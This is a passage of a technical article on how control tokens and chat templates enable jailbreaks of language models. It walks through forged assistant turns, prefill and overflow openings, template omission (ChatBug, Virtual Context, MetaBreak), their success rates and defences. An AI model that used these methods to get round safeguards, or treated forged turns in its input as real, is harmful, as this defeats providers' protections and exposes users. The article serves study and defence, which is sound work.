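# Control tokens as a route to jailbreaking language models

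## How a conversation becomes one stream of tokens

A chat model is a language model that a developer has trained to answer messages. It works by taking a sequence of text and continuing it. For the model to hold a conversation, software combines all the messages into one sequence and inserts a few reserved symbols that mark who is speaking and where each turn ends. Developers call these symbols control tokens or special tokens.

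A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse or its provider forbids. Most jailbreaks rely on wording, such as a fictional frame or a persuasive pretext. In others, the attacker omits, forges or imitates control tokens, so that the model treats one speaker's words as another's or receives a sequence unlike the conversations on which it learned to refuse. People who never talk to the model can exploit the same weakness by placing text where the model will read it. OpenAI described the problem in 2023 in the document that introduced its first chat format, and researchers were still measuring it in autumn 2026.

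### Tokens, ids and vectors

Before a language model processes text, a program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters, and replaces each one with its id, a number from a fixed vocabulary. *MetaBreak* (Zhu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Tell me a story", which a tokenizer could cut into four tokens, one for each word. The model then looks up each id in a table to get the token's embedding vector, a long list of numbers. It uses the vectors and their order to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process until the model produces a token that signals the end or the text reaches a length limit.

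The model receives token ids rather than characters. If the same characters can be encoded as different ids, the model receives different inputs, even though a person reading the log sees the same string. This matters little for ordinary words, but it is the source of the problem with control tokens. Each control token has its own reserved id and vector, and the tokenizer never splits it or merges it with neighboring text. But it usually also has a spelling, a short string with unusual punctuation, so that programmers can write it down.

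### From a list of messages to one sequence

Chat programs store a conversation as a list of messages, each with text and a role. The role identifies the source of the text: the user, the assistant (the model), the system (standing instructions from whoever runs the service) or a tool (the output of a program the model called). Software writes out this list using a chat template, a fixed pattern of control tokens and role names. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the manual for a widely used programming library, the result "is still just a sequence of tokens".

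OpenAI's guide to harmony, the template of its gpt-oss models, uses a chat of two messages as an example. The user asks "What is 2 + 2?" and the assistant answers "2 + 2 = 4." The gpt-oss models are open-weight, meaning that their parameters, tokenizer and template are public. Before the model has produced anything, the sequence consists of these pieces, in order.

| Piece | Kind | Id | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
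| Marker that opens a message | control token | 200006 | template |
| The word "user" | ordinary text | an ordinary id | template |
| Marker that ends the header | control token | 200008 | template |
| "What is 2 + 2?" | ordinary text | several ordinary ids | the user |
| Marker that closes the message | control token | 200007 | template |
| Marker that opens a message | control token | 200006 | template |
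| The word "assistant" | ordinary text | 173781 | template |

The sequence deliberately stops after the word "assistant". This leaves an assistant turn open and empty, so the most likely continuation is a reply. Hugging Face warns that without this opening, a model may do something odd, such as continuing the user's message instead of answering it.

From here on the model writes both control tokens and words. OpenAI's guide shows a raw reply as a list of 36 ids, seven of them reserved. The reply begins with a short working note in a separate channel (harmony keeps reasoning apart from the text meant for the user). Then the model closes that message, opens another and gives the answer, which takes eight ordinary ids. The digit 2 has the id 17 both times it occurs, and the digit 4 has the id 19. The last id, 200002, signals to the serving software that the model has finished. If the user then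 asks something else, the software puts the answer back into the sequence, replaces that last marker with the ordinary end-of-message marker, adds the new question and sends the whole sequence through again. The model receives its own earlier words as input in the same form as everybody else's, and only the markers and role names label them as its own.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, write a prompt with one user message as a formula:

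$$x = b \oplus r_1 \oplus m \oplus e \oplus b \oplus r_2$$

The sign ⊕ joins sequences end to end. The tokens $b$ and $e$ begin and end a turn, $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the roles of user and assistant, and $m$ is the message. In normal use, the user supplies $m$ and the software supplies the rest. A control-token attack changes the tokens around $m$, adds tokens after $r_2$, or hides copies of the surrounding tokens inside $m$. The hidden copies can form a forged turn, which is text inside one message that looks like a separate message from another role.

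Templates differ from model to model. Hugging Face's manual shows two chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, that were trained from the same base model but use different markers, and it warns of drastically worse performance with the wrong ones. The markers therefore have no built-in meaning and get their effect from training.

### How training turns a marker into a boundary

Developers first train a base model on a large body of text. The base model can continue any kind of text and isn't specialized for conversation. In the next stage, instruction tuning, the developers format many example conversations with the chat template and train the model further on them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), a public statement of how the company wants its models to behave, describes models fine-tuned on inputs in conversation format, in which the model plays a single participant, the assistant.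 In such data, a helpful answer always follows the assistant's marker, and the closing marker appears only after the answer is complete. By learning to predict this data, the model learns to switch roles at the markers.

Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, give the same explanation at the level of the vector. Reserved markers appear in this stage of training only at real boundaries, so the vector can become a signal that a new turn, possibly with new instructions, has begun. They have some direct evidence from a test in which a tool's output contained a forged turn that called for one tool while the user's task called for another. The prompts had identical characters, but the forged markers were encoded either as their reserved ids or as ordinary tokens. For three base models and the instruction-tuned version of each, the researchers compared the model's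 internal score for the attacker's tool with its score for the user's tool. In all three pairs, the reserved ids shifted the scores toward the attacker's tool more in the tuned model than in its base. Three pairs are not many, and the explanation is the researchers' own interpretation, but it is hard to see what else could cause the difference when the text is identical.

Safety training uses the same layout. Developers show the model harmful requests in the user's turn and reward a refusal in the assistant's turn. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that in models of that period, such as Llama-2-7B-Chat, safety training changed the model's predictions mostly in the first few tokens of the reply, compared with its base model. Refusals mostly opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers started a base model's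 output with one of these phrases, the continuation was likely to be safe too, even though the model had no safety training. Refusal in these models therefore depended heavily on the few positions just after the assistant's marker. An input that shifts the marker, or fills those positions before the model does, interferes with refusal. These findings date from 2024 and may not hold for models trained since.

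Roles are also ranked by authority. The *Model Spec* puts the platform's instructions above the developer's, the developer's above the user's, and the user's above anything in a tool's output. Under it, the model should treat instructions in a tool's output only as information. The guide for gpt-oss has a similar order. A marker therefore determines how much authority the text after it has, which gives attackers a reason to forge one.

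Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a model could identify the speaker by finding the most recent control token and reading the role name next to it, which a two-layer network could do. Training does not force a model to learn this rule, because cruder rules give the same answer in ordinary conversations. The models tested in the paper also infer the speaker from the style of the text.

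### When a user types the marker

At the start of March 2023, OpenAI released its programming interface for ChatGPT and a description of the underlying format, ChatML (Chat Markup Language). Rickard (2023), in *ChatML and the ChatGPT API*, found the format more interesting than the interface, although developers could not yet use the format directly. OpenAI has since taken the description down, but a copy that edwardzjl (2023) saved as *openai's chat markup language* is still on GitHub.

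OpenAI promised that ChatML would make the source of every piece of text explicit to the model, especially the boundary between human and AI text. It saw this as a chance to "mitigate and eventually solve injections", since the model could tell the developer's instructions from the user's. The promise holds only when a program keeps the control tokens as separate labelled entries in a list, with the messages as plain text between them. A program can also write the whole conversation as one string, which OpenAI named the "unsafe raw string" format and warned against because users can inject turns by typing the markers' spelling in their messages.

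Labeling text does not by itself make a model follow the label, so there was also a weakness unrelated to encoding. OpenAI admitted that it had so far trained on only a few system messages and that its models were influenced much more by examples from users.

OpenAI removed the ChatML file from its Python repository after version 1.0 of the library. When a developer, hanchung.lee, asked about ChatML's future on OpenAI's forum, the reply was that OpenAI had no current plans to publish it again. Years later, OpenAI fully documented its harmony format, for models that people run on their own machines.

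The French developer Mistral AI had the same problem. Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* explains that its first tokenizer treated the markers around a user's instruction as plain strings and split each into perhaps three tokens. This was wasteful, and any user could break the template by typing the markers. From the second version on, Mistral made the markers exist only as ids. The documentation still prints a spelling for them for human readers, but the tokenizer never uses those strings as markers, so it treats a typed marker as ordinary text.

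Many tokenizers do not work that way by default. Simon Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, demonstrated this in two lines of code with Phi-3, a small open-weight model from Microsoft. In Phi-3's vocabulary, the marker that opens the assistant's turn has the id 32001. (*Phi3TokenizerHelper.cs*, a source file from the .NET Foundation, gives the same number, along with 32010 for the user's marker, 32006 for the system's and 32007 for the end of a turn.) Willison gave the tokenizer the assistant marker's spelling as a plain string, as it would arrive in a user's message, and the tokenizer returned the single id 32001. With the option split_special_tokens turned on, the same string became six ordinary tokens: 529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989 and 29958. The id 29989 occurs twice because the same punctuation mark stands on both sides of the word. In the first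 case the model receives a genuine start of its own turn, and in the second it receives a look-alike marker, which is ordinary text that resembles a control token but has no reserved id.

Suppose a user's message consists of the question about 2 + 2, the spelling of the end marker, the spelling of the assistant's marker, and then the words "2 + 2 = 5." With the option off, as it is by default, the tokenizer turns both spellings into reserved ids. The resulting sequence matches what the software would have produced if the model had really given that answer, so no one could tell the forged boundary from a real one by inspecting the ids later.

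Willison credits the comparison in his title to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. A carelessly written program builds its query by pasting a visitor's text into the middle of a command. A visitor who types SQL syntax instead of a name can then end the programmer's command and start another, such as one that deletes a table. The database executes it because it receives a single string, with no record of who wrote which part. A program that pastes user text into a chat template and tokenizes the whole string makes the same mistake. In Karpathy's thread, which survives in a repost under the title *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, he insists that user input is untrusted data and blames the tokenizers' interfaces and defaults for making the error so easy. He also mentions an effect with no counterpart in databases,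 which is that stray control tokens produce sequences of a kind absent from the model's training, so its behaviour on them is hard to predict.

The comparison with SQL injection fits the error better than the fix. Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that no text can become a command. Reserved ids allow the same separation at the tokenizer. But a database parses its input by formal rules, while a language model relies on patterns learned in training, so a look-alike marker in ordinary tokens may still affect it.

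The library that Willison used had offered split_special_tokens since August 2023. He thought that its function for applying chat templates should handle the problem correctly, but he wanted confirmation. Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, audited 256 deployed chat tokenizers and found instead that all of them turn typed markers into reserved ids, and that 99.6 per cent also do so through that function. Edelman and colleagues describe control tokens as markers that can never appear inside a message, which is correct for the design but not for the defaults.

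### Four kinds of access

What a user can do to the template depends on how the user reaches the model.

In a chat window, the user supplies only the text of a message. The provider's software adds the markers, the roles and any system message, and the user cannot remove or rearrange them. The user's only option is to type a marker's spelling into the message and hope that the tokenizer converts it into the control token. The user must know the spelling, which is public for open-weight models even when they run on someone else's servers. Zhu and colleagues consider this route closed for proprietary models because their makers keep the templates private. But secrecy offers little protection, and OpenAI published its format in 2023.

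Developers can use a chat API (an interface through which one program calls another) to send a list of messages with a role for each, and the provider applies the template. The caller cannot omit a marker but does choose the roles, and so can include assistant turns that the model never wrote. The provider's software wraps these turns in genuine control tokens. Zhu and colleagues count this as indirect manipulation of the special tokens, and it works without any knowledge of the template. Some interfaces also allow a prefill, where the caller supplies the first words of the assistant's reply and the model continues them. This has legitimate uses, such as Hugging Face's example of supplying the first few characters of a reply that must be in a machine-readable format. When Jiang and colleagues tested commercial models in 2024, they could not alter the template through the interfaces for Claude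 and Gemini, but they could still put words at the start of the reply.

A raw completion API takes one string and returns its continuation. Chat applications began this way. Include Security's *Improving LLM Security Against Prompt Injection* (2024) describes how, before OpenAI had an interface with roles, developers joined their own instructions and the user's text into a single prompt and sent it to an older model. When a chat model is served through a raw completion API, the caller is responsible for the template and can write it correctly, leave it out or use another model's. If the service accepts token ids instead of text, the caller can insert control tokens without going through the tokenizer, and Yang and colleagues say that no fix to the tokenizer can prevent this.

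With local weights, the user has the model's files and runs them on their own machine. They can edit the template, feed in any ids, change the vectors or train the refusals away. A forged marker has no barrier left to get past, so the security question about jailbreaks concerns the other three kinds of access. However, owning the weights does not protect anyone against other people's text. Zhan and colleagues assume an attacker who controls only the characters of one tool result, while the victim runs the model and the tokenizer.

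### Jailbreak or prompt injection

Two attacks use these markers, and they differ most clearly in who writes the hostile text and whom it harms. In a jailbreak, the user writes text that gets the model to produce something the provider has ruled out, and the harm falls on the provider or on whoever is affected by what the user does with the output. In a prompt injection, a third party writes the text and places it in material that the model will read for its user, such as a web page, an email or a file, and the user is normally the victim. The literature uses the terms more loosely. Wikipedia's article *Prompt injection* also includes a direct kind, in which the user attacks the developer's application, which is closer to a jailbreak because the user writes the text. Some cases are borderline, such as a job applicant who hides white text in a résumé so that an employer's software gives it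 a good rating.

The distinction matters for defence because a jailbreak has to overcome a refusal, while an injection may ask for something innocent, like forwarding an email, that the model would do if its user asked. Refusal training is little help against such an injection, since the attacker only needs the request to count as the user's. Edelman and colleagues describe this kind of attack as exploiting the ranking of roles rather than trying to get round it.

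For both, researchers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that count as successes under a study's own scoring rule. Jiang and colleagues define it as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of harmful responses}}{\text{number of input queries}} \times 100\%$$

and then score the same responses by two rules. Under one, a response is harmful unless it matches a list of stock refusals. Under the other, a second language model judges whether it is harmful. For one of their attacks on Vicuna, an open-weight model of 2023, the two rules gave 90.6 and 40.4 per cent. Much of the gap must be output that neither refused nor did any harm, rambling for instance, which the list of refusals cannot catch.

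Studies of injection count other events as successes. Zhan and colleagues record a success when the attacker's tool appears among the model's next calls, and Yang and colleagues when a given string appears in the output. Edelman and colleagues also compare the result with how often the model carries out the same request when it comes from the user. A 60 per cent success rate can therefore mean quite different degrees of danger in two of these papers, and only comparisons within a single study, under one rule, are very informative.

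## ChatBug: leaving out the template or starting the model's reply

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests in conversations that follow its chat template. In June 2024, Jiang and colleagues tested what happens when a user departs from the template. They named the weakness ChatBug and attributed it to the model learning a rigid format that users don't have to follow, and many models may not check whether they do.

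### Two departures

The ChatBug paper represents a normal prompt $x$ as a message $m$ surrounded by the turn markers $b$ and $e$ and the roles $r_1$ (user) and $r_2$ (assistant). The user should control only $m$.

In a format mismatch, the user changes or drops the pieces around the message:

$$x' = b' \oplus r'_1 \oplus m \oplus e' \oplus b' \oplus r'_2$$

Each primed piece can differ from the model's own template or be empty. If all of them are empty, the model receives only the question "What is 2 + 2?" instead of a user turn containing the question, followed by an open assistant turn. The user can also use another model's full template.

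In a message overflow, the template stays intact, but the user keeps writing past the point where the model should take over:

$$x' = x \oplus s$$

The extra sequence $s$ is the beginning of an answer, such as "The sum of the two numbers is", and the model continues from there. An API's official prefill feature produces the same sequence. In an attack, $m$ is a request that the model would refuse and $s$ is the start of a reply that complies.

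The researchers first tested on 50 requests how each departure changed the probability of a particular harmful answer. Leaving out all the control tokens raised the probability of the answer's first tokens by a factor of about $10^{10}$. An increase that large could come from only a tenfold rise at each of ten tokens, because they measured openings of up to ten tokens and the probability of a sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities. With overflow, the probability rose as they supplied more of the answer, from zero tokens up to nine.

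### Results on eight models

The main experiment used AdvBench, a set of 520 requests written to provoke harmful answers. It tested the chat versions of four open-weight models (Vicuna 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B) and four commercial models (GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus). Each response got two scores, one from the list of stock refusals and one from a moderator model, Llama Guard 2. The table gives the moderator's scores for the open-weight models, in per cent.

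| Input | Vicuna | Mistral | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request in the correct template | 3.7 | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| No template | 40.4 | 55.6 | 12.7 | 50.0 |
| ChatML instead of the model's template | 37.9 | 9.0 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| Vicuna's template instead of the model's | – | 4.6 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Overflow, same opening for every request | 89.4 | 83.8 | 36.4 | 84.2 |
| Overflow, opening that restates the request | 88.5 | 53.9 | 20.8 | 93.5 |
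| Overflow, openings written by an uncensored model | 95.2 | 90.4 | 31.3 | 94.1 |

Llama-3 gave no harmful answers to plain requests. It gave them half the time without its template, and 84.2 per cent of the time when its reply began with a fixed affirmative opening. The fixed opening produced harmful answers more often than the missing template on all four open-weight models. On GPT-3.5, the missing template produced them more often, in 76.9 per cent of cases compared with 51.0 per cent for the fixed opening.

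The researchers could test only overflow on the other commercial models. The fixed opening raised the rate of harmful answers from 2.1 to 83.5 per cent for Gemini and from 0.0 to 24.2 per cent for Claude 3 Opus. Claude 2.1 gave harmful answers in only 8.5 per cent of cases with the fixed opening, but in 83.1 per cent when the opening restated the request.

The scores for openings that restate the request should be read with some caution. On GPT-3.5 the moderator classified 58.1 per cent of these responses as harmful, but only 30.2 per cent contained no refusal phrase. At least 27.9 per cent must therefore have contained a refusal phrase and still been classified as harmful. Some may have been harmful answers with an apology attached. If the moderator's input included the supplied opening, it may also have flagged words that the attacker wrote.

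All eight models date from 2023 or early 2024, and a 2025 retest found no advantage for ChatBug. The numbers are good evidence of how models of that generation refused, but they don't measure the risk from current ones.

### Why starting the reply works

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* offers an explanation for overflow. Let $x$ be a harmful request and $h$ a harmful answer whose first token is $h_1$. The probability of the whole answer is

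$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can bring this product close to zero by making only the first factor small. The second factor, the probability of the rest of the answer once it has begun, can stay near one. The flaw doesn't show in ordinary use because the model never writes $h_1$. An attacker who supplies $h_1$ removes the first factor, leaving only the second.

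The usual training methods do little to teach a model to refuse after its reply has begun harmfully. People who write example answers for a model to imitate don't begin with harmful instructions and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores replies the model wrote itself. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalized for continuing one.

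The shortcut was also easy to find, because even a base model is mostly safe when its reply starts with a refusal phrase. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests, starting the reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut base Llama-2-7B's rate of harmful responses from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent.

The researchers then ran the attack on the safety-trained chat version, using the first tokens of harmful answers they had prepared. It succeeded 42.1 per cent of the time with five tokens, 51.5 per cent with ten, 56.1 per cent with twenty and 57.0 per cent with forty. Most of the effect came from the first five tokens, as the explanation predicts.

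The researchers also tried to remove the cause. They built 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off after up to 100 tokens and turns into a refusal, then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on a mix of these and harmless requests. Afterwards, only 2.8 per cent of attacks with five supplied tokens succeeded, and 4.5 per cent of those with forty. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent.

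This result alone is weak support for the explanation, because the training examples had the same form as the attack and the model could have learned to recognize it. Two other attacks provide stronger evidence, because they also became less effective although neither appeared in the training data. One uses an automated search to find a string to append to the request, and its success rate on AdvBench fell from 65.6 to 19.0 per cent. The other samples many replies under different settings until one is harmful, and its success rate on HEx-PHI fell from 54.9 to 11.3 per cent. Both normally succeed by getting the model past its opening refusal, so deeper training should weaken them if the explanation is right.

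But an affirmative opening does not always produce a harmful answer. Claude 2.1 resisted the fixed opening but complied when the opening restated the request. Llama-2 produced no harmful answer in almost two thirds of the cases with a fixed opening. In these models, something still worked against a harmful answer after the reply had begun.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that open an assistant turn into replies that were already under way and examined the model's internal state at those tokens. Harmful and harmless replies were clearly separated there in Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek, gpt-oss and other model families, and became easier to tell apart the further the reply had run. So the models represented the harmfulness of what they were writing well past the opening, but often went on writing it. The "shallow" part of their alignment may be the influence of this information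 on the next token.

### Why leaving out the template works

Format mismatch needs a different explanation, since the attacker writes none of the reply. Jiang and colleagues say only that the changed format may lead the model to interpret the input differently. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that the safety mechanisms of aligned models tend to rely on the template region, the fixed tokens between the user's request and the start of the reply. They want developers to train models to rely on this region less.

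The tokens that open the assistant's turn are a plausible place for a refusal mechanism because they occur in the same position in every training conversation, after the whole request and just before the model begins its reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* also fits this account, since it locates the clearest safety signal at these tokens. If refusal depends on what the model computes there, leaving the tokens out of the prompt would prevent that computation, which would explain the rise from 0.0 to 50.0 per cent on Llama-3.

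Llama-3 still refused almost every harmful request when its template was swapped for another. The attack success rate was 0.2 per cent with ChatML and 1.5 per cent with Vicuna's much simpler template, which only names the two speakers. If the refusals depended on Llama-3's own markers, ChatML should have raised the rate about as much as using no template did. Jiang and colleagues conclude that safety training carries over from one template to another.

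According to the paper's appendix, none of the four open-weight models had ChatML's markers in its vocabulary, so every tokenizer broke them into ordinary tokens with no reserved ids. Llama-3 refused anyway, so its refusals can't depend on reserved ids alone. The model probably needs some recognizable sign that an assistant's reply comes next, and plain text can probably provide it. Without any sign, the input is just text to continue, as it would be for a base model.

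Even this looser version doesn't fit every model, though Leong and colleagues claim only a tendency. Vicuna gave harmful output for 37.9 per cent of requests with ChatML, nearly as many as the 40.4 per cent with no template. GPT-3.5 gave harmful output for 77.7 per cent with Vicuna's template, slightly more than with none. Llama-2 without a template still avoided harmful output for 87.3 per cent of requests, so the wording of the request must have been enough to trigger most of its refusals. Mistral was safer with another model's template than with its own, which neither explanation predicts. Vicuna and Llama-2 have the same vocabulary and started from the same base model, yet with ChatML Llama-2 gave harmful output for only 3.3 per cent of requests, against Vicuna's 37.9. Jiang and colleagues therefore rule out the vocabulary as the cause. The difference presumably comes from how each developer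 trained the model afterwards.

*Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) describes an attack that belongs to both types. Adding a single space to the end of the template could get past a model's refusals, although the space removes no marker and adds no words in favour of the request. One explanation places refusal in the last tokens of the prompt, and the other places it in the first tokens of the answer. The space comes between the template and the reply and affects both, so this result can't show which explanation is right.

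The same study also shows that a mismatch can easily happen by accident. Of the eight open models in the study, only four came with a paper describing the template used in training, and five had a template configuration on Hugging Face. Someone who guesses the format wrong may unintentionally disable some of the model's refusals.

### Countermeasures on Vicuna

Jiang and colleagues tried three defences on Vicuna, which had the highest average attack rate of the open-weight models. Self-Reminder surrounds the request with text telling the model to be responsible. SafeDecoding uses a second, specially trained model to make unsafe tokens less likely as Vicuna generates its reply. For adversarial training, they fine-tuned Vicuna on examples of both departures, each paired with a refusal. They measured helpfulness with MT-Bench, which scores a model's answers in multi-turn conversations. The attack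 rates below are the moderator's, in per cent.

| Defence | No template | ChatML | Fixed opening | Opening that restates the request | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4 | 37.9 | 89.4 | 88.5 | 6.28 |
| Self-Reminder | 16.3 | 2.7 | 63.3 | 86.2 | 6.07 |
| SafeDecoding | 55.0 | 3.3 | 90.0 | 83.7 | 5.93 |
| Adversarial training, 5 epochs | 2.6 | 33.3 | 23.1 | 30.8 | 6.15 |
| Adversarial training, 20 epochs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 6.4 | 6.02 |

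The first two defences worked against ChatML but did little against overflow. A reminder in the prompt is poorly suited to stopping an answer that has already started. Adversarial training for twenty epochs, or passes through the examples, nearly eliminated all four attacks.

The defense lowered Vicuna's MT-Bench score from 6.28 to 6.02. Jiang and colleagues call this drop significant because it takes Vicuna from roughly the level of Llama-2's 70B chat model to below the 7B version. They conclude that there is a trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

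The trade-off looks less regular in their appendix, where they repeated the training with ordinary harmless requests mixed in. In one run of five epochs, MT-Bench rose to 6.36, above the undefended model, while the two overflow attacks still succeeded in 17.3 and 19.2 per cent of cases. When they trained on the same mix for twenty epochs, MT-Bench fell to 5.26 and the overflow rates climbed back to 50.6 and 66.0 per cent. More training made the model both less helpful and less safe, which suggests that the recipe was unstable. The loss of 0.26 points was measured in one setup and doesn't show how much helpfulness a repair loses in general. The retraining of Llama-2-7B-Chat on interrupted harmful answers also reduced helpfulness only slightly, though on a different model and test.

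The success of the twenty-epoch run is also narrow. The researchers trained the model on 60 per cent of their augmented AdvBench data and tested it on the other 40 per cent. The test used new requests but the same kinds of attack as the training data, so a different template or an unusual opening might still work.

### Which interfaces still allow it

Both departures from the template require more access than a chat window gives. For format mismatch, the caller has to control the whole sequence the model receives. OpenAI's own API did not allow this in 2024, but Microsoft's Azure service let callers lay out the whole prompt for the same GPT-3.5 model, so Jiang and colleagues could test the attack there. The protection was part of OpenAI's interface and did not apply when the model was reached through Azure.

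Raw completion interfaces have since become less common. Anthropic's earlier interface for Claude, Text Completions, had developers type the labels for the human and the assistant into a single string. Its replacement, Messages, takes a list of messages with roles, and Anthropic adds the formatting. This prevented format mismatch but still allowed prefill. The "Putting words in Claude's mouth" section of the migration guide explained that a developer could end the list with an unfinished assistant message, which Claude would continue.

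Anthropic recommended prefill for a long time. Its guidance, still online in October 2025, called it a "powerful technique" for skipping preambles, enforcing an output format and keeping a character consistent in role-play. By then, prefill already did not work with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons before it answers, and a prefill ending in a space produced an error. The rule against a final space also blocks the single-space attack, whether or not that was its purpose.

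According to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, Claude 4.6 and all later models, along with Claude Mythos Preview, reject any request that ends with a prefilled assistant message. The page gives no reason for the change, which may be unrelated to ChatBug. It directs developers to system instructions or to structured outputs, a feature that holds replies to a given format. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that prefill code written for Claude Haiku 4.5 can fail on Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October 2026.

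In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for the interface, still listed three models from the remaining generation, 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 was due to retire on 30 November 2026 and Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, while Haiku 4.5 had no end date on the page. The page also describes one exception for newer models. If a model refuses partway through a reply, a developer can retry the request on another model and include the text the first model had already produced. Anthropic issues a credit token with the refusal that authorizes this single prefill.

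The rule seems to apply to Claude on at least one other company's platform too. In a Databricks forum post, *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, cormierjohn reported the same error from Claude Opus 4.7 on Databricks' service.

The ban covers only the final message, so callers can still include earlier assistant turns that Claude never wrote. The reference page has an example of such a conversation. But Anthropic rejects a request if the caller has altered the model's thinking in the latest assistant message.

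Anthropic's rules do not cover other developers' models. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (January 2026), researchers at Huawei tested 32 open-weight models and eight commercial ones, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Based on the commercial results, they warned that text-completion interfaces and user-defined reply prefixes still posed a safety risk, and they called for safeguards in how companies deploy their models. For open-weight models, whoever runs the server decides whether to add such safeguards.

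## Virtual Context and MetaBreak: fake assistant turns in a user's message

Someone who can only type a message can try to get the effect of a prefill by writing an assistant turn into the message. They word the forged turn as if the assistant had already agreed to the request, and the model continues from there. In the arithmetic example, the user would type the question, the assistant's marker and the words "The sum of the two numbers is". As in ChatBug's overflow attack, the aim is to get past the first few tokens of the reply.

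### Virtual Context

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Context*, tested this idea in June 2024, the same month in which ChatBug appeared. They construct the message as

$$I = x \oplus \text{SEP} \oplus O_x$$

Here $x$ is the request, SEP is the separator that the template puts between the user's text and the reply, and $O_x$ is an opening that agrees to the request. The attacker has to know the separator but nothing else about the model.

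The researchers sent 104 AdvBench requests to five models, first on their own and then with a forged assistant turn. An attack counted as a success if the response contained no phrase from a list of refusals. GPT-4 also graded how harmful the responses were, from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Model | Success, plain request (%) | Success, forged turn (%) | Mean harm score, forged turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.0 | 74.0 | 3.45 |
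| GPT-4 | 0.0 | 43.3 | 2.74 |
| Vicuna 13B | 2.0 | 71.2 | 4.46 |
| Mixtral | 3.8 | 34.6 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2 70B | 1.0 | 50.0 | 4.03 |

The average success rate with the forged turn was 54.6 per cent. Adding the forged turn to four existing jailbreaks raised their average success rates by 18 to 55 percentage points, although it made one of them less effective on GPT-3.5 and Vicuna.

The two measures of success seem inconsistent. On Mixtral only 34.6 per cent of attacks succeeded, yet the mean harm score was 4.44. If the other responses had been plain refusals with a score of 1, the mean would have been at most 2.4. The list of refusal phrases probably explains part of the discrepancy, because it includes everyday expressions such as "never" and "is not". Harmful answers containing a listed phrase counted as failures, and useless answers without one counted as successes. The true rates could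 therefore be higher or lower.

It is also unclear how much of the effect came from control tokens. Because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are closed models, the researchers used GPT-2's special tokens on them and could not confirm that those tokens worked, yet GPT-3.5 had the highest success rate. Vicuna's template separates the speakers with ordinary words, which have no reserved ids. The example prompt in the paper also puts the request inside a small decoding exercise, which could weaken refusals by itself. Zhou and colleagues say that the forged turn was the core of the method, but they give no separate figures for the exercise. The experiment shows that some form of forged turn worked on models from 2023 and early 2024, but it can't show that reserved ids were the reason.

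### The second assistant header

On a hosted service, the platform wraps whatever the user types in its own template. In the notation used for ChatBug, suppose the message $m$ contains a question $q$, a forged boundary and an opening $s$:

$$m = q \oplus e \oplus b \oplus r_2 \oplus s$$

After the platform has added its template, the model receives

$$x = b \oplus r_1 \oplus q \oplus e \oplus b \oplus r_2 \oplus s \oplus e \oplus b \oplus r_2$$

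With a real prefill, the sequence would stop after $s$ and the model would finish the sentence. Here the platform closes the turn and opens another assistant turn, so the model has to begin a new reply right after an unfinished one. Training conversations normally alternate between user and assistant, and Zhu and colleagues argue that a model may never have been trained on two assistant turns in a row and is likely to refuse. The extra header also puts the model back at the start of a reply, where most refusals by older models occurred.

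MetaBreak, which Zhu and colleagues published in October 2025, includes a way to make models accept this malformed dialogue.

### MetaBreak on four open-weight models

The researchers ran four open-weight models on their own server: Llama-3.3 70B, Qwen-2.5 72B, Gemma-2 27B and Phi-4 14B. They compared MetaBreak with plain requests and the earlier token attacks on 440 requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. The table gives success rates in per cent.

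| Input | Llama-3.3 | Qwen-2.5 | Gemma-2 | Phi-4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 31.6 | 32.3 | 10.2 | 37.7 | 28.0 |
| ChatBug, format mismatch | 32.3 | 37.0 | 8.9 | 24.3 | 25.6 |
| ChatBug, overflow | 30.2 | 37.7 | 10.2 | 37.7 | 29.0 |
| Virtual Context | 29.8 | 31.1 | 19.3 | 58.6 | 34.7 |
| MetaBreak | 87.3 | 45.2 | 45.5 | 69.8 | 62.0 |
| MetaBreak, markers replaced by random ordinary tokens | 37.7 | 34.3 | 11.4 | 31.1 | 28.6 |
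| Affirmative opening forced on the model locally | 86.6 | 55.2 | 54.8 | 68.6 | 66.3 |

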